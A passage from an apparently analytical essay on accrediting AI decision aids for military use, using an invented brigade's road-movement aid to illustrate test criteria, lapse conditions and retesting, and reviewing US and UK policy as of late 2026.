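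The instruction allows an organization to be the accreditor, but a named person is better because no individual has to answer for an organization's signature. Officers change posts every few years, and a successor who has never read the limits cannot enforce them. The successor should either read and sign the record or let the accreditation lapse.

The statement below is for the invented brigade. It fits on one page, and the full test report would stand behind it.

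| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Accepted with limits, October 12, 2026 |
| **Version** | Road-movement aid 3.2, with the language model released in July and the standing instructions of August 14 |
| **Intended use** | Brigade logistics planners rank three to five of their own supply plans by hours, to decide which to examine first |
| **Criteria and results** | Hours within 15 percent on at least 90 of 100 unseen drives: 93. At least 18 of 20 planners can name the factors that the ranking leaves out: 19 |
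| **User test** | Planted bridge errors caught: 29 of 40 with the aid and a sketched route, 30 of 40 without the aid |
| **Data** | Road and vehicle databases less than 24 hours old; drive logs from May and June 2026, which the developers have not seen |
| **Assumptions** | Every bridge carries its listed load; fuel is available where the plan says; the enemy does not interfere |
| **Known weakness** | Five of 12 estimates for mountain roads were off by more than 15 percent |
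| **Limits** | Lowland roads only, enforced by the software; teams sketch a route before seeing the ranking; planners have at least two hours and reject no plan because of its rank |
| **Testers** | The division's analysis section, without the developers |
| **Lapses** | With any change to the model or instructions, a move to another theater, a new use, or on October 12, 2027 |
| **Responsible** | The brigade commander, by name and signature |

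The planners will rarely open this page while they work, so the software should show the main limits next to the ranking. It should state them directly, such as "not tested on mountain roads", and leave out the word "accredited", which could sway officers as the label "tested" swayed the West Point cadets.

### Who should decide

Davis and Blumenthal feared that central accreditation would produce models that were "blessed" but invalid. They thought combat contains too many unknowns for anyone to certify a complex model as correct, and that an office far from a study cannot tell whether a model suits that study. They also expected good analysts to lose interest if their job was to run approved models, and thought agencies could use certification to gain power over one another and shut out competitors.

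GAO's auditors worried more about organizations judging their own models, and asked for common guidance and periodic independent review. Neither request requires a central office that approves models, so the two sides disagreed less than it seems. Davis and Blumenthal did propose a central office, an Office of Military Science with about $30 million a year, but it would have helped agencies judge whether a model suited a particular job without making the decision for them.

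The department's current rules divide the work in a similar way. The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority over how models represent foreign forces, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is responsible for terrain, and each service validates the representation of its own forces. The organization that uses a model must still get it accredited for its own purpose.

Davis and Blumenthal's point about context applies even more to language models, since one model can summarize reports for one staff and rank targets for another. A single approved model would also expose every staff to the same weaknesses. But Davis and Blumenthal assumed that the office sponsoring a study could judge a model, and most staffs that use an AI aid cannot. A brigade cannot find out which battles a language model has memorized or check 3,000 cases each time the vendor releases a new version.

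A sensible way to divide the work for AI would be for a central laboratory to test each new language model once and publish the results, without ruling on whether the model is fit for use in general. The commander would then accredit one configuration of the model for one use. For high-risk uses such as ranking targets, reviewers from outside the command should also have to agree, because a commander who wants the tool is poorly placed to judge it.

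Central offices make mistakes too, and their mistakes spread further. The agency with the final word on foreign forces still listed the school at Minab as part of a naval base. Users therefore need a way to send corrections back.

A central office that had to approve every use would also need far more people than the department has assigned. If only a tenth of the department's 378 reported AI use cases ran on a language model that changed every month, the office would have to make about 450 decisions a year. The division that promotes responsible use of AI in the department had three people in February 2026, which works out to about 150 decisions each.

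### When an accreditation should lapse

An accreditation should lapse when a change could make the old test results misleading. A new version of the language model is the clearest case, because a vendor can improve a model's average performance while making it worse at one task. New standing instructions can have a similar effect.

New data is harder to judge. The brigade's road database changes every day, and the aid was tested with daily updates, so an ordinary update should not end the accreditation. Switching to a database from a new supplier should end it, because that supplier could measure bridge limits differently or leave out small roads.

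A new theater is a reason to accredit an aid again, even if the software has not changed. Tests on paved European roads do not show that an aid can estimate a march through sand, just as Hulse's rates of advance provided little information about anywhere except Western Europe and Italy.

People often start using an aid in a new way without announcing it. The brigade accepted its aid for deciding which plan to examine first, but busy planners may begin to open only the top plan. The software can log how often they open the others, and the accreditor can step in when that rate falls.

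Some changes, such as roads breaking up over a winter, happen too gradually to trigger a review. The aid can catch these by comparing its estimates with the actual time of every drive. An aid that just meets the brigade's standard, with 10 percent bad estimates, would produce ten or more bad ones in a batch of 50 only about 2 percent of the time, so ten is a reasonable alarm level. If the true rate rose to 25 percent, the alarm would go off more than 80 percent of the time.

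### Which tests to repeat and which to automate

| Change | Repeat in full | Automate |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Fresh held-out cases; user test with planted errors | Old cases; reworded, reordered and renamed requests |
| New standing instructions | Expert review of the text; a fresh sample of cases | The same checks as for a new model |
| Daily database update | Nothing, unless a check fails | Checks for old dates and impossible values |
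| New theater | Comparison with real outcomes there; check of a sample of database entries; user test | Reworded requests with the new place names |
| New use | Everything, starting with the statement of use | Only checks that still suit the new statement |

Rerunning old cases takes little effort and can show that a new version has lost an ability. It gives weaker evidence of improvement, since the developers may have tuned the new version on those cases. The total score can also hide changes. Suppose versions 3.2 and 3.3 both get 93 of 100 drives right, but 3.3 is right on six drives that 3.2 got wrong and wrong on six that 3.2 got right. A planner who has learned when to distrust 3.2 would now distrust routes that 3.3 gets right and could miss its new errors. The accreditor should read the six new failures and list any pattern among them as a limit.

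Accrediting a tool again after each update gives bad versions more chances to pass. A tool that makes serious errors in 5 percent of its answers has just under a 5 percent chance of passing the 59-case test. If a vendor released 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is about 45 percent. Testing each version on 107 cases would bring the yearly chance back to about 5 percent. That would take almost 1,300 fresh cases a year, so a program with monthly updates would have to collect test cases all year.

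User tests take the most working time to repeat. In the supply-route test, each two-person team needed about 260 minutes for its ten cases, so 40 teams used nearly 350 working hours. A shorter test, in which each team does only five cases with the new version, takes about 80 working hours. Automated tests cannot replace user tests, because a more accurate version may make its users less watchful.

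Meanwhile, the old version can stay in service. The staff can run the new version on the same requests without acting on its answers, which also produces test cases from real work. The contract has to allow both versions to run, because if the vendor switches off the old one on release day, the staff must choose between an untested aid and no aid at all.

### The rules in late 2026

American policy now calls for both faster adoption and more assessment, mostly in separate documents. The main provision on assessment, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), is part of the annual defense authorization act that became law on December 18, 2025. It orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-department team, led by the department's chief AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, test procedures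 and the "time periods for validating" models. The team must also set levels of assessment based on the risk of each use.

The deadlines are long by the standards of AI. The team was due by June 1, 2026, and its framework is due a year later. The department then has until January 1, 2028, to assess all its major AI systems, by which time models released in 2026 will be old.

The definition of a major system also leaves a gap, because it covers only systems that at least 500 people in the department use each year. Maven easily passes that threshold, but a target-ranking tool used by 40 analysts would not, however dangerous its mistakes. According to Lawfare, the same act directs the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, and those standards may cover some of the smaller tools.

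Three weeks after the act became law, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which uses the Defense Department's new name. The Department of War (2026) tells its AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can be in service within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The memo requires the ability to deploy within 30 days but does not order every staff to switch by then, so an accreditor could keep an older version for high-risk uses without violating it.

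The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could apparently waive the accreditation rules in the 2024 instruction, which are department policy, but it could not waive Section 1533, which is statute.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It calls for making the most advanced models available "without delay", but also for testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and it names assurance as one of its four pillars. The most useful provision for an accreditor requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that the military depends on. An accreditation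 for version 3.2 is of little use if the vendor can replace that version without approval, and this provision gives the accreditor a basis for refusing such a replacement.

The memorandum also ordered the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, or by October 3. It does not specify whether the methods will be public. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor funds the work. Their criticism is largely fair, although the memorandum does assign the test methods and a joint assurance strategy to specific officials. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not announced their status.

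GAO's October report describes the people available to oversee this work. The AI office writes the guidance on responsible AI, and the services and agencies carry it out. By February 2026, the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions for this work, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. Officials blamed competing priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

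GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use case each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified its operational risks. The Air Force answered that its vendors' models were not transparent about their data or algorithms, so an accreditor may be unable to get some of the entries it needs. Ten cases cannot represent all 378, and GAO collected the answers in the summer of 2025, before the January strategy. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but both recommendations were still open in late October.

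Congress may add more requirements. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the next defense authorization act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). An earlier text from a House Armed Services subcommittee included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a program for reporting AI incidents. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

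### The case for speed

Advocates of fast deployment argue that delay also harms people. The Department of War describes military AI as a race in which rivals will use whatever the United States is still testing. Models are improving quickly, so a staff that waits a year for approval works with an older aid that makes mistakes a newer one would not. The department's strategy also treats use in the field as a kind of test, in which operators try a tool, report problems within days and get a corrected version before the enemy can adapt.

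The memo concludes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office runs the waiver board, says in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* that speed "defines victory in the AI era." Hegseth goes further in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, where he treats obstacles in testing, contracting and data sharing as operational risks, alongside other dangers to a mission.

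The argument is sometimes right. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 answers a month, 4 percent of them wrong. Nine in ten new versions halve the error rate, which avoids 20 errors a month. The tenth gets 12 percent of answers wrong, which adds 80 errors a month. Deploying each version immediately avoids an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10 errors in its first month, so delaying deployment for a month of testing would lead to more errors than it prevented.

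That holds if all the errors do equal harm. If the faulty version's extra errors are more than 2.25 times as harmful as ordinary ones, immediate deployment does more harm than good (0.1 × 80 × 2.25 = 18, equal to the expected gain). The advocates are probably right about summaries that analysts can check against the originals, but probably wrong about ranked targets, because users have learned to catch the old version's mistakes and not the new one's, and a single missed error can kill many people.

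Feedback from the field also works only for faults that operators notice, and they will seldom notice that a plausible target has an outdated database entry. Under the strategy, future funding is meant to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. Basing funding on usage would reward an aid that people like, whether or not its advice is good.

Kane and Chaudhry favor rapid adoption and think many of the old barriers deserved to be removed. But they argue that skipping evaluation defeats the purpose, because when nobody has established where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it.

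### Three existing schemes

NGA, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, runs the scheme closest to an accreditation program for AI. In August 2024, its director announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the pilot was intended to set a government standard for computer-vision models. It examined the methods and robustness of a program's "model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024).

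By May 2026 the agency had opened a 90-day accreditation process to companies. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that firms with accredited models could gain an advantage in winning contracts, because buyers would consider the models vetted for operational use. This approval is broader than the 2024 instruction provides for because it names no specific use, and a model vetted for finding ships in harbors may be poor at finding missile launchers under trees.

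The other American scheme is DoDM 5000.101, a Defense Department manual from December 2024 on the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The testing assesses how well the whole system, including its operators, works in realistic conditions. Operational testers report what they find, and other officials decide whether to field the system. An aid that a command buys as a software subscription may never go through this testing. The manual may change, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to bring their policies into line with it.

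Britain's Ministry of Defence concentrates on responsibility. Its ministry-wide directive of November 2024, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, requires the main organizations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and riskier projects to get approval at a higher level. This makes it harder for a tool to enter service without anybody having accepted the risk, but a senior officer still needs test results to judge its size.

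NGA's 90 days are three times the Pentagon's 30-day target, so a company that releases a model every month would have two newer ones by the time the first was accredited. Approving the developer's process partly solves this, because the process can stay the same while the models change. Aviation regulators similarly approve a factory's production system instead of inspecting every aircraft themselves. But unlike aircraft from the same production line, which are nearly identical, two language models from the same developer can give opposite advice, so each release still needs its own test on fresh cases.
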